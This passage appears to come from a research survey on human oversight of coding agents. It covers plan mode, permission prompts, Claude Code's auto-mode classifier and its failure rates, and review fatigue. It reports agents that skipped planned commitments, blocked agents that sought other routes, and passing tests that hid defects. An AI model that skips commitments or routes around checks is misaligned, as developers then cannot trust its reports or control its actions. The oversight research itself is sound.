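Felder and colleagues ran a closer test with newer models. As part of a comparison with Waypoint, 16 developers each planned a feature in the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex, with Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. They worked on Karakeep, an open-source bookmark manager that none of them knew. One of the two possible features, a trash folder for deleted bookmarks, was almost the same as the bookmark request used here. After the developers accepted their plans, agents implemented them without supervision.

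The developers usually got what they asked for into the plans. Of 46 requests about a plan's content, 38 ended up in the accepted version, six needed only an answer and two were left out. The researchers then searched the code, tests and logs for the 18 requests that amounted to commitments about behaviour, implementation or testing. The agents had followed 11 and failed to follow seven.

One developer noticed that hiding deleted bookmarks would require a separate filter in 83 places in the code. They asked for a different design, and the accepted plan had the application read its bookmarks through a shared data layer. The agent created this layer but connected only one of the 83 places to it. It added separate filters at the others, spread across 34 files. Someone who had read only the plan would believe that the rule for hiding deleted bookmarks was in the shared layer. If they later changed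 the rule there, the change would not affect most of the application.

The other six missed commitments concerned tests, final checks or delivering the work in stages. One developer asked the agent to copy the original ticket into the plan so that it could compare the finished work with every requirement. The accepted plan ended with this comparison, but the agent never made it. The step appears in the run's log only where the agent repeated the plan's text. A developer might reasonably have read less of the code because the plan included this check.

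None of the seven concerned what the feature should do for its users. When one developer asked for deleted bookmarks to stay in the search indexes but not appear in results, the agent did that. So the agent followed requests about behaviour better than requests about the structure of the code or how to check it.

The count of 18 includes only what the developers added, not what the agents proposed, so it doesn't show that the plans are a safe guide to behaviour. In another case, the agent stopped after the server-side work and left out the web and mobile changes that the plan called for. Its code also failed type checking, an automatic check that different parts of a program exchange the right kinds of data. Yet this implementation passed every test the researchers wrote for the feature, as did the other 15 implementations. Those tests covered the database and server but not the screens that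 people use. A developer who relied on the plan and the test results would have thought the feature was finished.

Eighteen commitments are too few to estimate how often agents break plans in general. Nobody was watching the agents either, so nobody could correct them along the way, though this resembles a developer approving a plan, letting the agent continue in auto mode and returning only when it has finished.

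### Developers who plan to stay in control

The strongest argument for planning comes from experienced developers who use plans but still pay attention to the code. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 such developers work with agents and surveyed another 99 between August and October 2025. All had at least three years of professional experience. The title refers to "vibe coding", in which people trust the agent's output instead of reviewing it carefully.

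Eleven of the 13 developers observed built new features, and all 11 controlled the design. Eight wrote their own plans, two revised drafts from the agent and one asked the agent to polish a plan they had written. Writing a plan differs from approving an agent's proposal because the developer has already chosen between designs and knows which parts are uncertain. Survey respondents also favored agents more for following plans than for making them. For following well-defined plans, 28 described agents as suitable and two as unsuitable, while for high-level planning, 13 found them suitable and 23 did not.

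These developers also kept each piece of work small. Two had plans of about 70 steps, but neither let the agent carry out more than six at once. Across the 13 developers, the typical prompt covered about two steps. One developer described a feature in detail, listed the steps and told the agent to do only the first. Code from a step like that is easier to review because the diff is short and the developer knows what should be in it. Nine of the 13, all working in their own field, reviewed every change the agent made rather than relying on the plan alone.

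People probably review more carefully when two researchers are watching, and the survey respondents were users of AI projects on GitHub, who were likely to be enthusiastic about AI. The observations also date from 2025. Approving a plan can now lead straight into auto mode, so developers have to choose more deliberately to work two steps at a time.

Three of the 13 developers worked on tasks outside their field and did not necessarily read the agent's code. One had the agent draft the plan, drew on general engineering experience to review it, and checked the results by using the application. These developers still took some care. Two refused to let the agent install extra software packages, and one traced faulty behaviour with a debugger. But they relied most on the plan or the running program where they knew the least about the code. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed similarly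 trusted agents with unfamiliar technology. Developers who know little about the code would also find it hardest to notice a constraint missing from the plan, or a shared data layer that the finished application barely uses.

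## Permission prompts and automatic approval

After a developer approves a plan, the next chance to stop the agent is usually a permission prompt. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the harness pauses for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. For the bookmark request, the developer could see a prompt for every file edit, every test run, and the command that adds the new field to the database. Only the database command could easily do lasting damage, but its prompt appears in the middle of a long series of harmless ones.

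### Why people stop reading prompts

A developer can approve a request with one keystroke and let the agent continue, while refusing it means stopping to think and perhaps telling the agent what to do instead. Since almost every request is harmless, approving without reading nearly always gives the same result as reading carefully, and takes less time. Prompts therefore encourage developers to approve by habit, and the first serious mistake may come long after the habit has formed.

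Many developers say they don't read permission requests carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed a wider group, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of these, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the paper considers a likely underestimate. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but said that after many similar requests, "I stopped caring". Another said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster.

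People check some prompts more closely than others, though. In the same survey, 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. Approving routine requests with little scrutiny is sensible if a developer can tell at a glance which ones are not routine.

Permission prompts are often hard to review because they show a command and not its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks ordinary but lets the agent run any code in the script. The paper analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not give them enough information (a few reports fall under both). The reports cover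 only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often careless approval does harm.

### Approval rates and standing rules

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August, Anthropic's figure was 97%. The company doesn't say whether it calculated the two figures the same way, so the difference may not reflect a real increase. A high approval rate also doesn't prove that people aren't reading the prompts, since most are for routine commands.

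Careful review is a less plausible explanation for the settings people choose. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. In June 2026, 49.5% of active terminal users had written at least one allow-rule, which lets matching shell commands run without a prompt. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

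An allow-rule can be narrow, for example covering only the command that runs the project's tests. But 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which permits nearly as much because an interpreter runs any program the agent writes. If both figures are shares of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. The 97% approval rate covers only the prompts that remained after these rules took effect.

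Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as deliberate preferences, since someone who keeps clicking "allow" may just be tired or short of time. A harness that learned permissions from those clicks could permanently allow actions that the developer approved only out of fatigue or haste.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic also tested directly whether people notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode's classifier on the same commands.

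The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. The published totals give this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both checks together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone.

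Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is good evidence of habituation, though Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Repetition can't explain most of the failure, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on.

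Anthropic sells the product that won this comparison. The testers also probably performed worse than they would at work. They were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing of their own at risk and little sense of which commands were normal. Some may have assumed that nothing in a study could do real harm. Anthropic calls them professional testers but doesn't say how much programming experience they had. The experiment shows that people can approve an obviously dangerous action, but 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often developers would stop an agent from deleting their own database.

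The results also leave out false alarms, which matter because a checker could catch every dangerous command simply by blocking everything. Anthropic's March tests did measure them, and the classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from the company's staff.

People did much better in a different experiment. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a study in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned tasks, such as buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. They saw only 18 prompts, in plain language, and more than a third were for unrequested actions. Any of these differences could have kept them more alert than Anthropic's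 testers. The unrequested actions were also milder, and some people may have welcomed them, since 30 of 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight.

In another of Yan's groups, a model let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. This did not improve the outcome, because participants approved 46% of those seven. In auto mode, by contrast, the classifier itself blocks the action.

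Anthropic examined real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and developers who work on live systems may have kept manual approval because their work was riskier, which would produce the same gap.

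### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's current documentation sets out a fixed order for each action:

1. Claude Code applies the developer's own rules for allowing, refusing or asking, but sets aside allow-rules broad enough to let any program run.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder, with a few exceptions.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, mainly shell commands and network requests.

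The classifier is a separate model from the one doing the work. It checks for actions that are destructive, hard to reverse or directed outside the trusted environment, and whether the developer authorised them. For the bookmark application, it would probably allow a command that adds the new field to a test database on the developer's machine, but by default it blocks changes to the structure of a live database.

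Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier sees the developer's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. A quick first pass errs towards blocking, and a slower second pass reasons about whatever the first one flagged. In the March tests, the second pass cut wrongly blocked actions from 8.5% to 0.4%. It also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%, on a set of only 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user intended. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. The classifier now runs on a newer model by default, so these rates may be out of date.

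The tester experiment may have had a lower miss rate than March (11% compared with 17%) partly because its commands were clearly dangerous. Judging the 52 real cases often required knowing what the developer had meant. For instance, when a developer asks an agent to tidy up a pull request, it's unclear whether the agent may overwrite the pull request's history.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to finish the task. This keeps long jobs moving, but the agent's actions can be hard to follow. One of the people Salerno and colleagues interviewed had refused several requests from Codex by hand, and the agent then tried a different route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the limits they had tried to set.

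Auto mode goes back to prompting the developer after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session. Once the developer approves the pending action, automatic checking resumes. Developers can also write rules that always require a prompt for particular actions. If a developer tells the agent "don't push" in conversation, the classifier treats that as a limit too. This limit can be lost if the harness later condenses the conversation and drops the message, whereas a written deny rule stays in place.

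Another way to reduce prompts is to run commands in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits which files and networks they can reach. The harness can then let commands run without judging each one. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites a figure from Anthropic that sandboxing reduced the number of prompts in Claude Code by 84%. The protection depends on configuring the sandbox's limits correctly, and work that needs the network or the wider machine requires exceptions.

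### From an option to the default

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, presented the mode as a "middle path" for people who wanted to start a large task and walk away. The alternative was to skip permission checks altogether, which Anthropic considered unsafe outside an isolated environment. In March, Anthropic said auto mode would give a lot of protection to developers who had been bypassing all checks, but was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approved every action.

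On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. People who had already chosen another default kept it, though Claude Code might prompt them once about switching. Auto mode later became the default for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. *Claude code 新手篇 8.5* (timwei, 2026) dates this change to 25 September. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

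Vonk (2026) moved all his work into auto mode in June, knowing what it did and accepting the risk. In *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, he points out that a default also applies to people who never thought about it. The careful reviewers whom Anthropic had in mind in March now also start in auto mode, unless they or their company choose otherwise. Anthropic's August evidence compares the classifier with a typical user clicking through prompts, so it doesn't show that these reviewers are better off. Anthropic still advises developers to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems.

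### Safe actions and correct code

Auto mode's classifier checks whether an action is dangerous, not whether the code is correct or whether anyone understands it. Most edits inside the project folder skip the classifier because, Anthropic says, developers can review them through version control. Auto mode is therefore designed to let through an edit with an ordinary bug, such as one that fails to exclude deleted bookmarks from search results.

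A few of the classifier's rules do concern the content of code. By default, it blocks an agent from disabling a test that guards security or committing a change that would leak secrets. These rules are meant to prevent harm rather than catch mistakes, so they would not normally apply if the agent removed an ordinary test of the bookmark search. Someone therefore still needs to check the finished code, although auto mode makes it easier to leave the agent alone until then.

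Of the developers who reviewed code carefully, 61% still often approved some agent actions without close review, which suggests that care in reviewing code does not always carry over to approving actions. Across the seven types of action Wu and colleagues asked about, the share who often approved without close review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

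Developers who said they inspected diffs were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. But 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how long and how often people had used agents.

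Approving a familiar action quickly can be reasonable, so these habits are not necessarily mistakes. The survey ran in August and September 2026, while Claude Code's default was changing, and it did not ask about allow-rules, so some respondents may have been thinking of actions that their harness no longer showed them. If developers already keep the two checks separate, removing prompts need not make them read diffs less carefully, but they would have to catch problems in the diff that they might otherwise have caught at a prompt.

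### What goes with the interruptions

Prompts also show the developer the work in pieces, which a classifier can't do. With manual approval, someone who reads the edits for the bookmark request sees the agent change the main page, then add the restore button. While the change is still small, they can notice that the agent hasn't touched the search. In auto mode, the same edits arrive together at the end. One person told Salerno and colleagues that it was hard to understand what the agent had done from the final result alone. In the survey, 31% said they reviewed changes step by step.

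A developer who approves prompts without reading them loses little of this. It is unknown how much other developers lose, because neither Anthropic's experiment nor these surveys tested whether people who answer prompts understand the code better afterwards.

The agent's own questions are a clearer loss, since auto mode discourages them unless the developer's request relies on them. In February, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) had called agent-initiated stops an important kind of oversight. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped on its own, the most common reason (35%) was to offer a choice between approaches. For the bookmark request, the options might be marking bookmarks as deleted or moving them to a separate table. Both are safe, so a classifier should block neither. In the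 survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

The February study also contains the best argument that people can supervise well without prompts. Anthropic analysed Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026 and found that users with fewer than 50 previous sessions let every action run automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

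Anthropic interprets this as a difference in method, with beginners approving each step and experienced users letting the agent run and stepping in when something needs correcting. That is consistent with the most common reason for interrupting (32%), which was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

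The rise is small, however. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, the same figures show that experienced users don't intervene much more often. They leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted, and the data can't show whether anyone was watching those turns. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. Some interruptions may also replace refusals, because a developer who has turned prompts off can't refuse an action at a prompt. The people who reach 750 sessions within a few months are unusually heavy users, who may have worked differently from the start.

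At the time of that study, Claude Code asked for approval by default. Experienced users had therefore usually seen many individual actions before they let the agent run alone, and may have learned from them when to step in. New users can now start with automatic approval. It is not yet clear whether they will learn when to interrupt without that practice. Bainbridge raised the same problem for later generations of plant operators.

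### The 25% rise in pull requests

Anthropic also argues that fewer interruptions mean more output. It reports that auto mode users among its Team and Enterprise customers ship about 25% more pull requests. It gives no method for this figure, so it's unclear whether it compared the same people before and after they adopted the mode or compared users with colleagues who hadn't adopted it.

These users chose auto mode, and people who adopt it early are probably keener on agents, run more of them at once and have more work that suits them. They might have produced more pull requests with or without it. A busy period could also lead someone both to switch on auto mode and to ship more. The August change would allow a fairer test, because it moved Team customers to the new default while Enterprise customers still had to opt in. If output rose faster on Team plans than on Enterprise plans in the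 following weeks, auto mode would be a more likely cause.

Some increase is still plausible. An agent that doesn't wait for approval can finish while the developer is in a meeting or asleep. Anthropic says that research agents at one customer, Nuro, work overnight and return finished pull requests by morning. But a count of pull requests doesn't show how large they were, whether they worked or how closely anyone read them, and each extra one gives reviewers more to read.

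## How much code agents write and how fast people can read it

Code review used to keep pace with programming. As Osmani notes in *Agentic Code Review* (2026), a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior colleague could write it. An agent can now produce a thousand lines in seconds, while people read no faster than before, so a developer who intends to read every change can still fall behind.

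### The time it takes to read a week's code

Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build coding agents and other software engineering agents for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* One said a week's commits (saved sets of changes) used to contain a few hundred lines and now contained 10,000 or 20,000. The developer said there was "really no way to read it" and that people had started to give up.

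Reading those commits would take 25 to 100 hours at an assumed pace of 200 to 400 lines an hour. The table also includes a much faster pace for comparison.

| Lines in a week | At 200 lines an hour | At 400 lines an hour | At 1,000 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.5 hours | 45 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 10,000 | 50 hours | 25 hours | 10 hours |
| 20,000 | 100 hours | 50 hours | 20 hours |

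The developer may have meant the commits of a whole team. Five people sharing the reading would each need 5 to 20 hours a week, which is possible but leaves much less time for other work. Another interviewee's figure was more clearly for one person, who had probably submitted more than 100,000 lines in six months, none of them written by hand. That is about 3,850 lines a week, or 10 to 19 hours of reading. Most of the interviewees worked at large technology companies and used agents every day, so their volumes are probably higher than usual.

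### Where the reading rate comes from

The assumed rate comes from studies of human-written code. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* describes a ten-month study at Cisco, ending in May 2006, in which 50 developers reviewed every change to a conferencing product. Across 2,500 reviews, they found far fewer defects per thousand lines once a review exceeded 200 lines. The article recommends reading at most 400 lines at a time, no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour, and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. Smart Bear, which sold Cisco the review software, analysed the data.

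The lower figure, 200 lines an hour, appears in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, in which Kemerer and Paulk (2009) analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and the other of 246. The programmers followed the Personal Software Process, a method in which people review their own work and record the results. Reviews at that pace or slower found more than half of the defects in the code, but could still miss a large share of them.

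These rates are 17 and 20 years old, and they concern finding defects, not learning code well enough to change it later. Kemerer and Paulk's programmers also knew the code because they had written it, whereas someone reviewing an agent's work must first work out what it does. But some generated code is repetitive, and a developer could read 83 nearly identical bookmark filters quickly, at the risk of missing the one that is wrong. Reading speeds at Cisco varied widely even for similar files and changes of similar size, so the calculation is only a rough guide.

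Its conclusion doesn't depend on the exact rate, though. According to the Cisco article, a reviewer who goes faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all. Even at 1,000 lines an hour, reading 20,000 lines would take half a working week.

### Company-wide output and useful work

Lyu and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that, by May 2026, Claude Code accounted for over 80% of the code the company merged. If one engineer's agents produced 500 lines a day, reading them would take 1.25 to 2.5 hours.

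One organisation that Lyu and colleagues studied went from about four million lines of AI-generated code a year to a projected 15 million a month. If people read 200 to 400 lines an hour and work 160 hours a month, reading the earlier volume once would take 5 to 10 people full time, and reading the projected volume would take about 230 to 470.

These figures measure how much there is to read, but lines of code are a poor measure of useful work. An agent that copies a function into five files adds more lines than one that reuses it, and makes the application harder to maintain. The interviewee who reported the 15 million lines could not put a value on them in pounds. They treated the number as a warning sign and did not think the company should use it to manage performance.

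Osmani cites data from GitClear, a code analysis company, showing that daily AI users produced about four times as much code as non-users but were only about 12% more productive than they had been a year earlier. He concludes that developers generate four times the code for about a tenth more value. But the fourfold difference is between different people, and stronger developers were more likely to use AI heavily, so some of them probably wrote more code to begin with. GitClear acknowledges that the same selection may partly explain the 12% gain.

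### Long runs, parallel agents and background tasks

Autocomplete assistants could add code only as fast as the developer accepted it. Coding agent harnesses have loosened that limit. Auto mode lets edits accumulate into one large diff, and many harnesses can run a task in the background or on a remote machine while the developer does something else. Developers can also start several agents in parallel, often giving each its own copy of the repository so that their edits do not conflict.

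Running agents in parallel produces more code without helping the developer read it any faster. Suppose a developer starts four agents after lunch and each returns a 500-line change by evening. Those 2,000 lines take 5 to 10 hours to read, so the developer will probably still be reading when the next batch arrives. The developer must also remember what each agent was asked to do and check whether the changes fit together. For example, two agents might each add a different way of hiding deleted bookmarks, and neither diff would look wrong by itself.

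A harness could block new work while too many finished changes are unread. Without such a limit, the number of tasks depends on how fast the developer can type requests. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes an extreme case, a healthcare platform whose operator had no formal training in software engineering. She could not realistically have reviewed the code line by line, however much time she had.

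### Rereading after a correction

The reading time above is for a single read. Few large changes are right the first time, and the developer may have to reread the whole change after the agent corrects it. A 1,000-line change takes 2.5 to 5 hours to read once, so rereading it after each of three corrections brings the total to 10 to 20 hours.

Review tools can reduce this work by showing only the lines that have changed since the last review. That is enough when a correction affects nothing else. But suppose the developer notices that the export still includes deleted bookmarks, and the agent fixes this by changing a function that the main page also uses. The main page's code stays the same, so it does not appear in the new comparison, but the page may now behave differently. The developer has already checked the page and has no obvious reason to look again.

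Interviewees told Lyu and colleagues that agents tended to add conditions to existing code and create new helper functions instead of reorganising what was there, which made the code slow to read. One interviewee found the same 1,000 lines in two places because the agent had left the old version behind, and readers had to understand both. Felder and colleagues cite research by Zhong and colleagues showing that reviews of agent-written code can need more back-and-forth than reviews of human-written code.

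### What pull request data show

The best evidence on how reviewers change over time comes from public GitHub projects. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025. Each person had reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests, mostly by Copilot, Devin, Codex and Cursor. Between each person's earlier and later reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less so.

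Reviewers also left fewer comments on specific lines. Between the first and last tenths of the reviews, ordered by experience, these comments fell 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The typical pull request stayed about the same size, so smaller changes do not explain the rise in approvals. Reviewers also did not become more lenient about everything, since approvals of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same period, although there were few of these in the last month.

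Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents deserved more trust, a growing backlog may have pushed them towards approval, or they may have stopped looking closely out of habit. The researchers favour habit, because the people whose approvals rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. They argue that reviewers who had only become more trusting would have kept inspecting the code as thoroughly as before.

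The number of comments is a weak measure of thoroughness, however, because a reviewer who reads every line of a good change may have nothing to write. Better code would produce more approvals and fewer comments, just as habituation would. The agents received updates during the study, and the researchers didn't measure whether the agents' code improved. Among people who reviewed code from several agents, approvals rose by similar amounts for Copilot, Devin and Codex. This suggests that the reviewers changed, but the comparison included only a few people, and all three agents may have improved.

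The median time from opening a pull request to its review also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Pull requests could have spent most of this time waiting in a queue, so the increase does not show that anyone read more slowly or carefully.

More recent company data show a similar delay. Osmani reports March 2026 figures from Faros AI, which tracked 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams as the teams moved from low to high AI use. Median review time rose by 441.5%. Pull requests merged without review rose by 31.3%, which Osmani attributes to reviewers who could not keep up. If that figure is a count and not a share, part of the rise would reflect the larger number of pull requests. Some teams may also have decided that minor changes no longer needed a reviewer. Osmani notes that Faros sells products in this market.

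Evidence on the size of changes is mixed. Yu and colleagues found that changes did not grow during 2025, but people interviewed by Lyu and colleagues in 2026 said that agents produced changes too large for reviewers to inspect meaningfully. The findings may differ because agents have begun to make larger changes since 2025, or because open-source projects are stricter about size than companies.

None of these datasets can show how much of the change in review comes from repeated exposure to agents, better code or heavier workloads. A stronger study would plant known defects in pull requests and randomly vary how many agent-written changes each reviewer had already seen. If reviewers who had seen more of those changes missed more of the defects, better code could not explain the difference.

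Surveys give more direct evidence that many developers do not read all AI-generated code carefully. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 people about what they do before running such code. A quarter read every line thoroughly, 45% read it but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30% skimmed it or ran it immediately. Some may read the code more carefully later, before merging it. *Agentic Fatigue and the Verification Gap* (2026) reports that 48% of developers always verified AI-generated code before committing it, in a survey of more than 1,100 developers by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools.

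### Verification load and fatigue

Reading for hours is also tiring. In *When Help Hurts*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 60 participants solve three Python tasks. The researchers compared working without AI to using the same model through editor suggestions, a chat window or structured prompts. They calculated a "verification load" score for each session from failed attempts, the time before the code first compiled, the amount of rewritten code, pauses and switches between activities.

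AI made the tasks faster and less demanding, and the solutions were more often correct. But stress and fatigue rose from one task to the next, and verification load statistically accounted for part of that rise. Checking may be what tired people, though failures and pauses could also mean that they were already tired or struggling. The participants used assistants on short exercises, mostly in a single session. An agent's 2,000-line change leaves much more to check, but the study can't show how much more tiring that would be.

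Other research suggests that AI's effect on workload depends on the task. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (2025) found that Copilot lowered the workload developers reported on set exercises, but in their everyday jobs they rated tasks done with AI as more demanding than those done without it. They may have used AI for harder tasks, which would produce this difference even if AI helped.

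Asking AI to explain the code does not necessarily save effort either. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), AI assistance increased the workload of people trying to understand code, regardless of their experience or the code's length. The paper attributes this to their having to understand the code while also comparing the AI's answers with their own reading.

If checking is this demanding, developers can't spend every spare hour on it. O'Reilly's *burnout and cognitive debt* reports the programmer Steve Yegge's advice to work with agents for no more than four or five hours a day. Over a five-day week that is 20 to 25 hours, and reading 10,000 lines would take all of them even by the most optimistic estimate. Yegge's limit is a rule of thumb, not an experimental result.

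### Targets and deadlines

Managers who want features quickly could cause shallow review with any tool, so the harness may not be the main cause. A pull request can stay open until someone reads it, and nothing in the harness's design forces a team to merge unread code. One developer told Lyu and colleagues that the AI-generated code contained a "landmine" that might eventually explode, but that they had no choice except to keep moving.

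Some companies reward engineers for volume. According to Harvard Business Review's *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026), Meta includes the number of AI-generated lines in engineers' performance metrics, and other firms reward employees for how much text their AI models process. Engineers at these companies benefit from starting another agent but may get no credit for reviewing a colleague's diff. The extra work falls on whoever has to review or maintain the code. In a survey by Syntax, cited in *The Asymmetric Verification Trap*, 65% of developers said they felt more daily pressure to produce.

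Time pressure can also worsen the checks that people do carry out. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which time pressure made errors from automation bias more severe but not more frequent. The participants were pathologists, so the result may not apply to code review.

Targets and tool design are hard to separate because each strengthens the other. One developer quoted in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) said, "now you can do more, so you feel like you need to do more", while still feeling accountable for checking the result line by line. Developers can feel this pressure even if no manager sets a target. The tools also make higher targets possible, since a manager could not expect 10,000 lines a week from someone who had to type them.

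Deadlines therefore only partly explain why developers fall behind on review. Developers also had deadlines when a week's commits ran to a few hundred lines, but they could catch up on the reading in an hour or two. At 10,000 lines, a later deadline helps only if the agents also write code more slowly. Incentives probably have a large influence on whether a team slows its agents to the speed of its reviewers. A company could test whether the harness also matters by keeping its targets the same and limiting how many unreviewed changes each developer may have open. If reviewers then found more planted defects, the harness's lack of a limit would be part of the cause.

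## Why developers miss defects in code that passes its tests

Developers who can't read every change closely have to decide which ones need a second look. They base much of that decision on what the harness shows when the agent stops, which is usually passing tests, a short list of changes and a statement that the work is done. For the bookmark request, the agent might report that deleted bookmarks no longer appear, the restore button works and all 14 tests pass. That message could look just as convincing if the agent had never touched the search page and deleted bookmarks still turned up in search results.

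A silent defect is an error in code that passes the checks the developer can see. Unlike a crash or a failed test, it gives the developer no reason to look again, so someone has to suspect a problem before looking for it.

### When one agent writes the code, the tests and the summary

When an agent misunderstands a requirement, its tests and summary can reflect the same misunderstanding as its code. For example, an agent that hides deleted bookmarks only on the main page may test only that page and truthfully report that the tests pass. The passing tests and confident summary then seem to support each other. Some of the developers described earlier took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, which is riskiest when the tests and code share the same error.

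Tests that a model writes from buggy code rarely expose the bug. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) compared tests that language models wrote from buggy code with tests they wrote from the corrected versions. Only about 3% of the tests written from buggy code caught the bug by failing on the buggy version and passing on the corrected one. Models given buggy code also wrote many more tests that passed on the buggy version and failed on the corrected one. Such a test is worse than no test because it fails when someone fixes the bug.

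Coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, doesn't solve this. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found that coverage correlated moderately with bug detection when models wrote tests from bug-free code, but only weakly when the code had a bug. Describing the intended behaviour to the model helps a little, but even with such descriptions and inputs known to trigger the faults, the corrected test suites in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) caught at most about 30% of the faults in model-written code.

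A test that someone else wrote is more independent, but it is less useful if the agent can run it while working. The agent can keep editing until the test passes and still leave out whatever the test doesn't cover. *Building to the Test* (2026) concludes that a passing score then doesn't show that the agent built what the developer requested, even if the agent didn't deliberately cheat.

*Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents avoid defects that nobody has mentioned to them. The researchers collected 212 pairs of changes from open-source projects in which a developer's first change introduced a defect and a second fixed it, typically about three months later. In one pair, a change to the testing tool Pytest passed review, but 23 days later users of the package manager conda found that Pytest was collecting test files from their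 installed packages. The researchers gave agents only the task for the first change, then ran the tests for both changes.

Across eleven models, the agents completed the stated task 60.7% of the time, but completed it and avoided the later defect only 14.8% of the time. About three-quarters of the solutions that passed the tests for the original task still had the defect. The agents did worse on defects that produced a wrong result without an error message (12.5%) than on those that raised an error (18.5%). All eleven models missed one defect that needed only a one-line fix.

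When five of the models received a description of the defect, they fixed it 91% of the time. Asking an agent to review its own finished work helped less. With the harness's built-in review command, Claude Opus 5 completed the task and avoided the later defect in 36% of cases, up from 25%. But the review also broke some working code, and the share of cases in which the model completed the original task fell from 78% to 68%.

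Patel and colleagues' results show that silent defects also get past human authors and reviewers, and that an agent's tests and self-review don't reliably find them. The results don't show how often agent-written code contains silent defects in general, because the study included only tasks on which human developers had made mistakes.

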